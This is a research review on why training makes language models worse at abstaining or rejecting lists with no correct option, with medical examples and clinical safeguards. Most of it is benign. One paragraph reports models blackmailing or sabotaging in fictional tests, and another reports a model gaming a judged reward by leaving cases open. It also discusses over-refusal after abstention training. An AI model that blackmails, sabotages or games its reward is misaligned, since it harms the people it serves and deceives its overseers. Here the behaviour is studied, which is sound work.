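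Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features helped produce that reply. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppressed them, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

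The same process can go wrong without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one he didn't write. Several of the known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, although the model lacked the relevant fact. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they often had to push features far beyond their normal range. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

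Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar signals in the smaller models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B for names of athletes, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the smallest Gemma model, strengthening the "unknown" signal made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

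Ferrando and colleagues found these signals in the pretrained Gemma models, and the same signals affected refusals in the chat versions, so assistant training seems to have linked refusal to signals that already existed. Further training on medicine might weaken that link or make more medical names register as known, but neither study tested this.

The idea is plausible. Yan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one medical specialty raised the probability of terms from all six specialties they studied. However, a term can become more probable without registering as something the model knows. The "I don't know" signal also depends on more than knowledge. A later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that asking the model to role-play as a child strengthens the signal even when the model knows the answer.

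Researchers could test whether fine-tuning creates false familiarity by comparing these signals in a medical model and its base model for common, rare and invented diseases. If it does, invented diseases should register as known in the medical model but not in the base model, much as people who considered themselves finance experts claimed to know made-up financial terms.

False familiarity should cause harm mainly in the trained field, with or without a list of options, and especially where the model has learned to recognise a disease but not the relevant detail. It is a poor explanation when the model has learned the correct diagnosis well but still picks an option from a list that omits it, because the familiarity is then justified.

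### Learning facts that are new to the model

Some AI researchers have suggested that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to make things up, because it is trained to give answers that its own knowledge doesn't support.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning examples.

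The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, and learning them made it worse on other questions. The researchers summarised the effect with a fitted equation,

accuracy (in %) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K is the share of all training examples that were known facts the model had learned to answer, and U is the same for unknown facts. If half the examples are unknown, a model that learns only the known half should score 40.6%. Learning the other half as well should lower this to 36.4%.

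Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. When training stopped at the best point, the model still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions it had reliably answered before. After 50 passes through the data, this fell to 55.8%. The damage also extended to kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company.

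Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the approved answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When training stopped at the best point, the model answered 59% of test questions and got 62% of those right, compared with 43% when it answered everything. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model had become more cautious partly by declining questions it could have answered.

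In a later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) question whether the damage comes from a habit of making things up. They trained a small Qwen model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, and its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%, so fine-tuning by itself wasn't the cause.

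The researchers then taught models invented facts about places with either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. Facts with realistic names did more damage as their number grew, while facts with codes did almost none, even when there were a million of them. A habit of making things up should have done similar damage in both cases, and a shortage of storage should have done more damage as facts were added, whatever the places were called. The results suggest that new facts interfere with the model's representations of similar things. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

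LoRA barely reduced this damage. Keeping the model's predictions close to those of an earlier version of itself limited the fall to about 2 points.

This interference could be considerable in medicine, where many diseases and drugs have similar names and share associations. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether models lost facts they had known, not whether they could decline to answer. Losing facts could make it harder for a model to rule out wrong options, but it can't explain why a model accepts a list that lacks the right option for a question it still answers reliably when that option is present.

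Some evidence still supports the idea of a learned habit. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites Kang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they learned to respond to unfamiliar training examples. It also cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This could make a cardiology model lean toward cardiology, similar to the way Hashem and colleagues reported that doctors lean toward their own specialties.

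### Rewards for right answers only

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers favours guessing over saying "I don't know", so it can remove a model's caution even if the model has forgotten nothing.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning changed refusal rates in four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all with answers, and every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused only 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. Refusals fell substantially in all four models, although their average refusal rates before training were only between 0% and 20%.

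The loss also spread to unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The researchers then repeated the training, replacing a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and giving a point for refusing those. The table shows refusal rates on unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, with 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, ordinary training | Factual questions, with 10% unanswerable |
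|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The unanswerable problems restored refusals in three of the four models. Using only 1% of them had little effect, and the small mathematics model needed 30%. Accuracy on ordinary mathematics usually fell by no more than 5 points, but by up to 10 on one contest.

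The factual results are harder to interpret. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to spot them, or it may now refuse nearly all factual questions. The researchers tested answerable questions only in mathematics, so their results don't show which.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar loss when they tested the Tülu 3 models after each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference training generally improved abstention, except when a question lacked necessary context. The final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made it worse. In separate tests, letting reasoning models reason for longer raised accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. Some models expressed uncertainty while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

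These results leave open whether the scoring or the training questions were responsible, because training only on answerable problems may also teach a model to answer every time. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) isolated the effect of scoring by varying it while keeping the same school mathematics problems. Their starting model, a small Qwen, was right about 70% of the time. At that accuracy, answering every problem beats abstaining on all of them only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 2.3 times the reward for a right one. After training, every model still answered at least 60% of new problems when the scoring favoured answering by a wide enough margin, and at most 20% when it favoured abstaining by a wide enough margin.

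The scoring alone therefore determined whether the models kept answering or mostly stopped. These shares don't show whether the models abstained on the right problems.

In another task, Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules and rewarded them for claiming that it did, even without a valid proof. When the reward favoured this claim strongly enough, the model made it nearly every time, but a probe trained beforehand could still recover the true answer from the model's internal activity. This resembles what Shi, Wang and colleagues found after fine-tuning, and it suggests that training can change a model's answers without removing the information it needs to give better ones.

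Reinforcement learning doesn't always make models worse at rejecting wrong answers. DeepSeekMath, which Góral and colleagues tested, became better at rejecting two wrong sums after reinforcement learning.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

| Possible cause | Where the damage should appear | What should reverse it | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted expectation | Lists of options, in any subject | Some flawed lists in training, or a lower threshold for "none" | The effect in image classifiers |
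| Forgetting | Any subject and format | Retraining on caution, quickly only if the ability survives | Fewer admissions of ignorance after fine-tuning, with signs that the ability survives |
| False familiarity | The trained field, with or without options | Unfamiliar cases from that field, with "I don't know" approved | Familiarity signals affect refusal, but nobody has tested domain training |
| Interference from new facts | Mainly facts similar to the new ones | Relearning the lost facts | More wrong answers, with no test of rejecting a list |
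| Rewards for right answers only | Any subject and format | Points for justified abstention, or penalties for errors | Fewer refusals after training on mathematics, including on factual questions |

The results so far suggest that training in one field changes a model's behaviour broadly, not only in that field. Mathematics training reduced refusals on factual questions, and medical fine-tuning affected answers to general questions about false premises. False familiarity with medicine can't explain either result, though it could make the problem worse within medicine.

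Both losses also appeared on questions without a list of options, so a belief that lists always contain the right answer can't fully explain them. A model might learn more broadly that every question has an answer, which would cause nearly the same damage as rewarding only right answers. Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment shows that rewards matter even when the questions stay the same. Showing that expectations matter too would require keeping the scoring fixed and varying only the share of flawed lists.

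The unanswerable problems in the study by Shi, Zhao and Song made missing answers more common and also let the model earn points by refusing. The Bayes example shows how these two changes could combine. Suppose a model solves half of all answerable problems and sees evidence that is nine times as likely when a problem is unanswerable as when it is answerable. If 1% of the training problems are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.08 points on average and answering earns 0.46. If 10% are unanswerable, refusing earns 0.50 and answering earns 0.25. The strength of the evidence is invented, but this could explain why a 1% share had so little effect in their experiment when 10% usually worked.

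How quickly a model recovers is a less reliable clue, because the model can learn to refuse too much. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test of when models should decline to answer, compared models trained to abstain with their base models. Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly 89.3% of the time, up from 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Its base model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions it declined. Other methods may do better. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) reports that rewarding a small model for abstaining and identifying the missing information improved its abstention while preserving strong performance on answerable questions.

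No study has traced a medical model's failure to reject a flawed list of options to any one of these causes. A useful test would compare a model before and after medical fine-tuning on medical and legal questions, with and without options. Each of these four types would include answerable and unanswerable questions. If performance fell only on questions with options, in both fields, that would suggest a shifted expectation. If it fell only on medical questions, both with and without options, that would suggest false familiarity. If it fell on all four types, forgetting and a general habit of answering would both remain possible. Researchers could then fine-tune a second copy of the original model on the same medical questions with some flawed lists added. If that copy still declined to answer unanswerable questions even though its weights had changed just as much, forgetting would be a less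 likely explanation.

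## Training methods that preserve the ability to reject every option

If a model picks wrong answers because its training questions always listed a right one, the obvious remedy is to add some questions with no right option. Developers can also mix general material into the training data, teach the model to say when it doesn't know, or reward it for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. These methods address different causes of early commitment, and most can also make a model withhold answers it should give. Nobody seems to have measured a medical model's false-action rate with and without any of them, so the evidence comes mostly from general models.

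### Adding questions with no right answer

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 general models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They kept only questions where "None of the above" could sensibly replace the right answer. For example, they excluded a question whose answer was "a fetus", because without that option "an embryo" would be a defensible choice. GPT-4o did most of the sorting and agreed with human reviewers on only 72.4% of a sample, so some unsuitable questions probably remain.

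The models averaged 73.8% on the standard questions and 35.0% when "None of the above" replaced the right answer. They averaged 67.4% when it replaced a wrong answer, so the phrase alone did little harm. The drop was smallest in mathematics, where a model can work out the answer and then look for it in the list.

The researchers then tried to correct the weakness by training a small model, Llama 3 8B. They wrote three versions of each training question: the original, one where "None of the above" replaced the right answer, and one where it replaced a wrong answer. The model answered each version eight times, and the researchers kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on its own correct responses and trained another with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative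 to the worse one. For comparison, they trained a third copy only on questions without "None of the above."

| Training | Standard questions | "None of the above" is right | "None of the above" replaces a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the phrase | 63.2% | 28.5% | 64.1% |
| With the phrase, fine-tuning | 62.5% | 49.5% | 55.0% |
| With the phrase, preference optimization | 63.6% | 57.7% | 54.7% |

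Preference optimization doubled the model's success on lists without a right answer, to 57.7%, though this was still 6 points below its accuracy on standard questions. When the right answer was present alongside "None of the above", both trained copies scored about 9 points lower than the comparison copy (last column), presumably because they sometimes rejected a sound list. Part of that gap exists because the comparison copy tended to avoid "None of the above", so it was often choosing among three options instead of four, which inflated its score.

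Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often lists are flawed. Let q be the share of lists without a right answer, and suppose every mistake costs the same. Preference optimization gains 29.2 points on flawed lists and loses 9.4 on sound ones, so it raises overall accuracy when

29.2q > 9.4(1 − q), or q > 0.24.

The comparison copy makes fewer mistakes if fewer than about a quarter of lists are flawed. In medicine the threshold could be lower, because acting on a wrong diagnosis is often worse than withholding a right one.

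On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, preference optimization raised the model's rate of rejecting flawed lists of options from 18.2% to 38.9%. But the same model answered only 29.8% of the standard GPQA questions correctly, and its accuracy when "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer fell from 39.0% to 30.0%. It rejected flawed lists more often than it answered standard questions correctly, so it may have partly learned to choose "None of the above" whenever a question looks hard.

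### How many such questions to include

The best evidence on how many unanswerable problems to include comes from Shi, Zhao and Song, who added them to reinforcement learning in mathematics. They tried shares of 10%, 30% and 50%, and 10% usually restored refusals.

Raising the share of unanswerable problems in training from 10% to 50% increased Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on unanswerable questions from about 80% to 95%. But its accuracy on answerable mathematics was about 45% at the 50% share, compared with 55% when training included no unanswerable problems. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 36% to 25% over the same range, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53%. The small mathematics model needed a 30% share to learn to refuse and lost accuracy only at 50%. So 10% is a reasonable place to start, but no single share suits every model. These accuracy figures don't show how many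 of the lost answers were unnecessary refusals and how many were failed attempts.

Faulty training problems are another drawback. Another language model wrote the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers judged about 87% of a sample to be valid. If some of the invalid ones had solutions, the reward trained the model to refuse problems it might have solved.

A developer also has to consider how often flawed lists occur where people will use the model. If half the lists in training are flawed, the model could learn to expect flawed lists just as often in a clinic where they are rare. Ordinary exam questions encourage the opposite mistake of expecting too few.

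### Mixing general material into medical training

Mixing general material into specialised training data might keep a model from forgetting what it learned earlier. A study in Griot's thesis tested such a mixture on Mistral 7B by training separate copies of the model on different parts of a large collection. The medical part contained 10,376 textbooks, 2,051 clinical guidelines, 11,332 UpToDate reference articles, exam questions, and text that another model had generated from the guidelines and articles. The general part contained examples of an assistant following instructions and made up about a quarter of the full mixture.

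| Training material | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral 7B) | 48.7% | 45.7% | 75.8% |
| General only | 47.9% | 46.4% | 74.6% |
| Medical exam questions only | 53.8% | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| All medical | 55.0% | 51.9% | 73.0% |
| All medical and general | 60.5% | 51.8% | 73.4% |

Adding general material to the medical material raised MedQA accuracy by 5.5 points, although general material alone didn't improve it. The addition made almost no difference on the other two exams. The best copy trained with general material had gone through its training data four times, compared with twice for the best copy without it. The general material may have helped by letting the model train longer before its scores began to fall.

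The study measured accuracy and had doctors rate the best model's answers, but it didn't measure whether models could reject every option. MetaMedQA results don't show whether training preserved that ability, because neither Mistral 7B nor internistai 7B, which Griot's team built from general and medical material, ever chose "None of the above" on that benchmark. It would help to test the last two models in the table on questions with and without a correct option, preferably with a base model that can already reject some lists.

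The proportions seem to matter too. *BioMamba* describes small models trained further on biomedical text, with or without general text. Its preferred mixture was 80/10/10. At 370 million parameters, a model trained only on biomedical abstracts had 69% higher perplexity on Wikipedia text than one trained on this mixture, meaning it predicted the text much less well. It was even slightly worse at predicting biomedical abstracts. Most of the other mixtures made the models worse on at least one general test.

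These results measure knowledge and prediction, and preserving those doesn't guarantee caution. If the general examples nearly always show an assistant giving an answer, they may reinforce the habit of answering. Mixing in general examples should protect rejection best when some show an assistant rejecting a bad question or list of options.

### Teaching a model to admit what it doesn't know

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method for teaching models to refuse. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the approved ones. They then added "I am sure" to the approved answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result. After training, the model answers a question and then adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

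After this training, LLaMA-7B declined 99% of the questions in one unanswerable set, compared with 21% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 97% in a set of questions with false premises, compared with 18%. But these sets contain no answerable questions, and the main results for answerable questions give accuracy only on those the model chose to answer, so neither result shows how many right answers it withheld. The model's confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than after ordinary fine-tuning, which is some evidence that it wasn't declining at random.

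Asking each question only once is a crude test of what a model knows, because a model that guesses blindly on a four-option exam gets about a quarter of the questions right. The method then teaches the model to be sure of those lucky guesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as unsure. This catches blind guesses but not wrong answers that the model repeats every time.

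Later work adapts the method to models that search for documents. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses R-Tuning alongside a variant that puts documents in the training prompts. The variant trains the model to refuse if it still doesn't know the answer with the documents' help. This should keep the model from learning to refuse questions just because it couldn't answer them from memory.

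R-Tuning is poorly suited to preventing one important kind of false action, which is choosing an option when none is correct. In the earlier appendicitis example, a model may be able to give the right diagnosis and still pick one of four wrong options. R-Tuning would label such a question as one the model is sure about. Unless the training set also includes lists without the right answer, the model learns to express uncertainty about questions it can't answer, but not to reject a list that has no correct option.

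### Rewarding honest confidence

R-Tuning's "sure" and "unsure" are too coarse for a doctor who needs 95% certainty for one decision and 60% for another. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model with reinforcement learning to give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to judge probabilities.

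Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, it scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 when right and −0.81 when wrong, an average of 0.09. If it states 50%, it scores 0.75 when right and −0.25 when wrong, an average of 0.25. Stating the accurate confidence gives the higher average, whereas ordinary right-or-wrong scoring would average 0.5 in both cases.

More generally, if the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals

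p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The logarithmic scoring rule for confidence would not have this property. An answer with an honest confidence of 50% would earn an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model could gain by giving answers it knew to be wrong.

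The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, each with up to ten paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer in a third of the questions, and both in another third. The table compares the new reward with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
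|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With the confidence term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on the questions used in training but lowered accuracy by about one point. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On tests outside its training data, the confidence of the model trained with the new reward was still off by 21 points on average. That model could also give high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

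The model always gives an answer, so this method withholds nothing unless somebody sets a minimum confidence. On HotpotQA, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one only about 69% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A minimum high enough to block most wrong answers would also block many right ones.

The reward could help with lists that contain no correct answer if training included them. Any answer the model chose from such a list would be wrong, so its reward would be −q², where q is its stated confidence, and it would do best by stating zero confidence. If every training list contained the right answer, the reward would favour confidence that is accurate only when the right answer is listed.

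### Learning when to close a case

Exam questions provide all their information at once, but a doctor usually has to decide whether to keep investigating. Bi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, trained a model to make that decision when investigating accidents and faults. They assembled 731 cases from official reports on aircraft, trains, ships, chemical plants and vehicle defects, and from server failures at an internet company.

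The model receives a short brief, a few pieces of evidence and the titles of the rest. For up to 15 turns, it keeps notes on its hypotheses and requests more evidence. It must then either close the case and state a cause, or leave it open and name what is missing. For the official reports, the right decision depends on whether the investigators determined the cause, so "cause undetermined" is sometimes correct.

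The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a general model, on 545 example investigations written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which had seen the official findings. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = D + s,

where D is +1 if the decision to close or not is right and −1 otherwise, and s subtracts points for faults such as citing evidence the model hasn't read. A correct decision that cites unread evidence earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

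The first two columns below cover 64 test cases, 23 with a known cause and 41 without. For the last two columns, the researchers removed either the evidence that supported the conclusion or the same amount of other evidence from the 23 cases with a known cause.

| Model | Closed cases with a known cause | Left undetermined cases open | Closed without the key evidence | Closed without other evidence |
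|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 81.2% | 18.7% | 87.0% | 92.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 44.9% | 93.5% | 26.1% | 52.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.2% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 92.8% | 100% |

Fine-tuning made the model far more cautious, but it failed to close 55% of the cases it should have closed. Reinforcement learning cut that to 19% while keeping most of the caution. But the final model still closed 61% of cases when the key evidence was missing, compared with 26% before reinforcement learning.

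The model also became more restrained without getting much better at finding causes. When GPT-6 Sol graded the answers, fine-tuning cut the share that overstated the evidence from 97% to 35%, while the share that named the right cause rose from 54% to 56%. Gemini named the right cause in 84% of cases but overstated the evidence in 91%. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers and found much less overstatement from every model, but it still rated the fine-tuned model as much more restrained than Gemini.

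Before fine-tuning, the model left 18.7% of the undetermined cases open. A copy fine-tuned only on investigations that ended with a cause left none open. Its smaller training set can't explain this, because a copy trained on half of all the examples, including open ones, left 93.5% open. Specialised training therefore made the same base model either worse or much better at withholding an answer, depending on whether the examples included open cases. However, leaving out open cases also removed most of the aircraft and vehicle investigations, which may have contributed to the difference.

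The researchers also tried rewarding the quality of the written conclusions, as judged by another model. The investigator then closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed, apparently because it had learned that leaving cases open was the safer way to earn points.

The final model averaged 83.3% across the two kinds of case, but a rule based only on a case's source, and none of its evidence, averages 83.0%. The rule scores this high because most aircraft and vehicle cases in the collection end undetermined, while most of the others end with a cause. Within each source, where the rule can score only 50%, the model averaged 74.1%, up from 48.2% before training. This is a better sign that the model had learned to judge the evidence, although some sources had only two or three cases with a known cause. The researchers had also used 22 of the 64 test cases when choosing which version of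 the final model to keep.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A model can learn to reject every option in one format without learning to hold back in general. Tam and colleagues found that, even before special training, a Llama 8B model chose "None of the above" 32% of the time when that was the correct option, but "Answer not found" only 13% of the time. They report results for the specially trained copies only with "None of the above", so the results don't show whether the training carries over to other wording. The evidence for BioMed-R1's training in recovering from wrong answers has a similar gap, because that training included the same opening sentences as the test.

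Results on other kinds of tasks are mixed. The refusal behavior that Shi, Zhao and Song taught with mathematics problems carried over to factual questions. But Abstain-R1, a small model trained to abstain on single questions, did poorly in the investigations by Bi and colleagues, and 44% of its attempts ended without a decision. Bi and colleagues' own models did better than the untrained model on 141 cases from new areas, including 20 medical cases, but no model was clearly better than chance within any single area.

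*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests why this matters, although it concerns a very different behaviour. It describes attempts to stop Anthropic's Claude models from blackmailing people or sabotaging work in fictional tests. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also reasoned about ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. Yet training on cases like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Such training can therefore hide a problem by improving the score that developers use to look for it.

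The researchers got equally good test results with one twenty-eighth as much text by using a different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. This training also improved results on a broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step that rewrote the responses to fit Anthropic's principles better.

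Blackmail in a fictional office has little in common with choosing a diagnosis, so the same approach might not work in medicine. The nearest medical equivalent would be to train a model on responses that explain which findings rule out each listed diagnosis, instead of responses that only choose "None of the above". To find out whether the model had learned more than the format, a tester could train it only on lists in which every diagnosis is wrong, then give it cases with no list, some of them missing a crucial test result. A model that had learned to weigh the evidence should ask for the result if it is missing and otherwise give a diagnosis.

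## Clinical safeguards and the tests and checks they suggest for AI

Only people who can train the model can use training remedies. A hospital that buys a finished medical model can still add safeguards, such as making the model reconsider its first answer or sending doubtful cases to a doctor. Researchers have tried many such safeguards on doctors and medical students, and most have helped a little or not at all.

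*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) is a meta-analysis of controlled experiments on tools that doctors could use while diagnosing. It estimates an average gain in accuracy of 0.20 standard deviations (95% interval 0.10 to 0.29), excluding three studies that trained people with the tool first. That gain would move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

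### A second look at the first answer

In guided reflection, a doctor writes down a first diagnosis, lists the findings for and against it, does the same for some alternatives, and then makes a final choice. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of different remedies in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* and found that reflection was the most consistently successful. Prakash, who also led the study of simulated emergencies, worked with two colleagues to pool the trials of reflection and found a gain of 0.38 standard deviations (0.23 to 0.52).

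In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 Dutch residents quickly diagnosed eight cases, four of which resembled cases they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. When they re-examined the look-alikes with guided reflection, their score rose to 2.03. First-year residents did better on the look-alikes than on the other cases, so only the more experienced group showed the bias. This fits the view that experience narrows thinking, but each year had only 18 residents.

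Everyone in that experiment reflected while looking at the case a second time, so some of the gain may have come from the second look alone. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues tested this with 167 physicians who had just sat the Swiss certification exam in internal medicine. The physicians diagnosed eight hard written cases quickly, then returned to each with one of four instructions. The table shows average accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

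| Instruction for the second look | First diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| List findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| List findings that contradict it | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| List both | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26 overall, and the four groups did not differ significantly. Looking for evidence against the first diagnosis was no better than looking for evidence in its favour, which is some evidence against the idea that doctors mainly need to challenge their own diagnoses.

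The kidney specialists and trainees in Bass and colleagues' study gained far more. They changed 35% of their first diagnoses, and corrections outnumbered changes from right to wrong by 96% to 4%. But they received new information about the patient before revising their diagnoses, and no comparison group got that information without the instructions to analyse it.

Reconsidering a diagnosis without new information can do harm. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) randomly assigned 186 students either to give a first impression or to reflect and name two or six alternatives. The students who reflected were right in 41% to 42% of cases, compared with 47% for first impressions, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who reflected corrected 30 wrong diagnoses and abandoned 40 right ones. The right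 diagnosis was on their lists in about 70% of cases, so they often thought of it and then chose something else.

Knowledge may explain part of the difference between these studies. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes an experiment in which conscious deliberation made residents more accurate on complex cases but made students less accurate. But students sometimes benefit. Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) showed 61 final-year students photographs of skin conditions in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*. Final accuracy was 50% for students who reflected and 38% for those who did a crossword instead. About half of that gap existed before anyone reflected, and the researchers had assigned students to groups by clinical rotation, not at random.

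Reflection did not make the students' confidence more realistic. On the six harder photographs, those who had reflected were 59% confident on average and right 23% of the time. A safeguard that relies on doctors to notice their own doubt would miss many of these errors.

The nearest counterpart for a language model is to have it reason before it answers, and the results are mixed. Guo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made the models they tested somewhat better at rejecting flawed lists, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that longer reasoning generally made reasoning models abstain less. Neither group asked a model to argue against an answer it had already given. The case for doing that rests on an analogy with doctors, and the Swiss trial gives little reason to expect much benefit.

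Asking for missing information has better support. Bi and colleagues trained an investigating model that could request evidence before closing a case, and after training it left far more of the undetermined cases open. But that result depended on training. In the health conversations that Handler and colleagues used, general models usually answered vague but harmless-looking questions without asking anything. A hospital could require a model to name, before answering, the missing fact that would most change its answer, but these results don't show whether an instruction alone would improve the answer.

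### Lists of possible diagnoses

Diagnostic checklists are meant to remind doctors of steps or diseases they might forget. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, by Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, found 14 studies that measured whether these checklists reduced errors, and seven showed an improvement. Studies with weaker designs found a benefit more often. Four of the five that compared accuracy before and after using a checklist found one, compared with two of the six randomised trials.

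Checklists that told doctors to do something, such as measure each interval on a heart tracing, reduced errors in five of seven studies. Checklists aimed at how doctors think reduced errors in four of ten. There were few studies of either type, and some checklists combined the two approaches. In one of the successful trials, a checklist for reading X-rays raised the share of abnormalities that doctors found from 41.9% to 50.1%.

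In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist lacks the right diagnosis. Their study may be the closest human equivalent of an AI test in which some questions have no valid option. Ninety medical students each diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for only half of the patients.

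| Help with the diagnosis | Right final diagnosis | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Instruction to write down possible diagnoses | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| The instruction and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| The instruction and a list without it | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

A list that included the right diagnosis helped students a great deal. With a list that omitted it, their accuracy fell from 49% with no help to 43%, a difference that could be chance. But students given the incomplete list were about 10 points more confident than those with no help, after adjusting for how hard the cases were (interval 3 to 17). Writing down possible diagnoses may account for some of that increase. The students were told that the list might not contain the right diagnosis, and they could write any diagnosis they liked, whereas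 a model answering a multiple-choice question has to pick one of the options.

An AI model that offers a doctor five possible diagnoses is giving her a checklist, and if the right diagnosis is missing, she may become surer of a wrong one. This is an inference, because nobody in the experiment used an AI system. A hospital could test it by giving doctors lists from the model, some that include the right diagnosis and some that don't.

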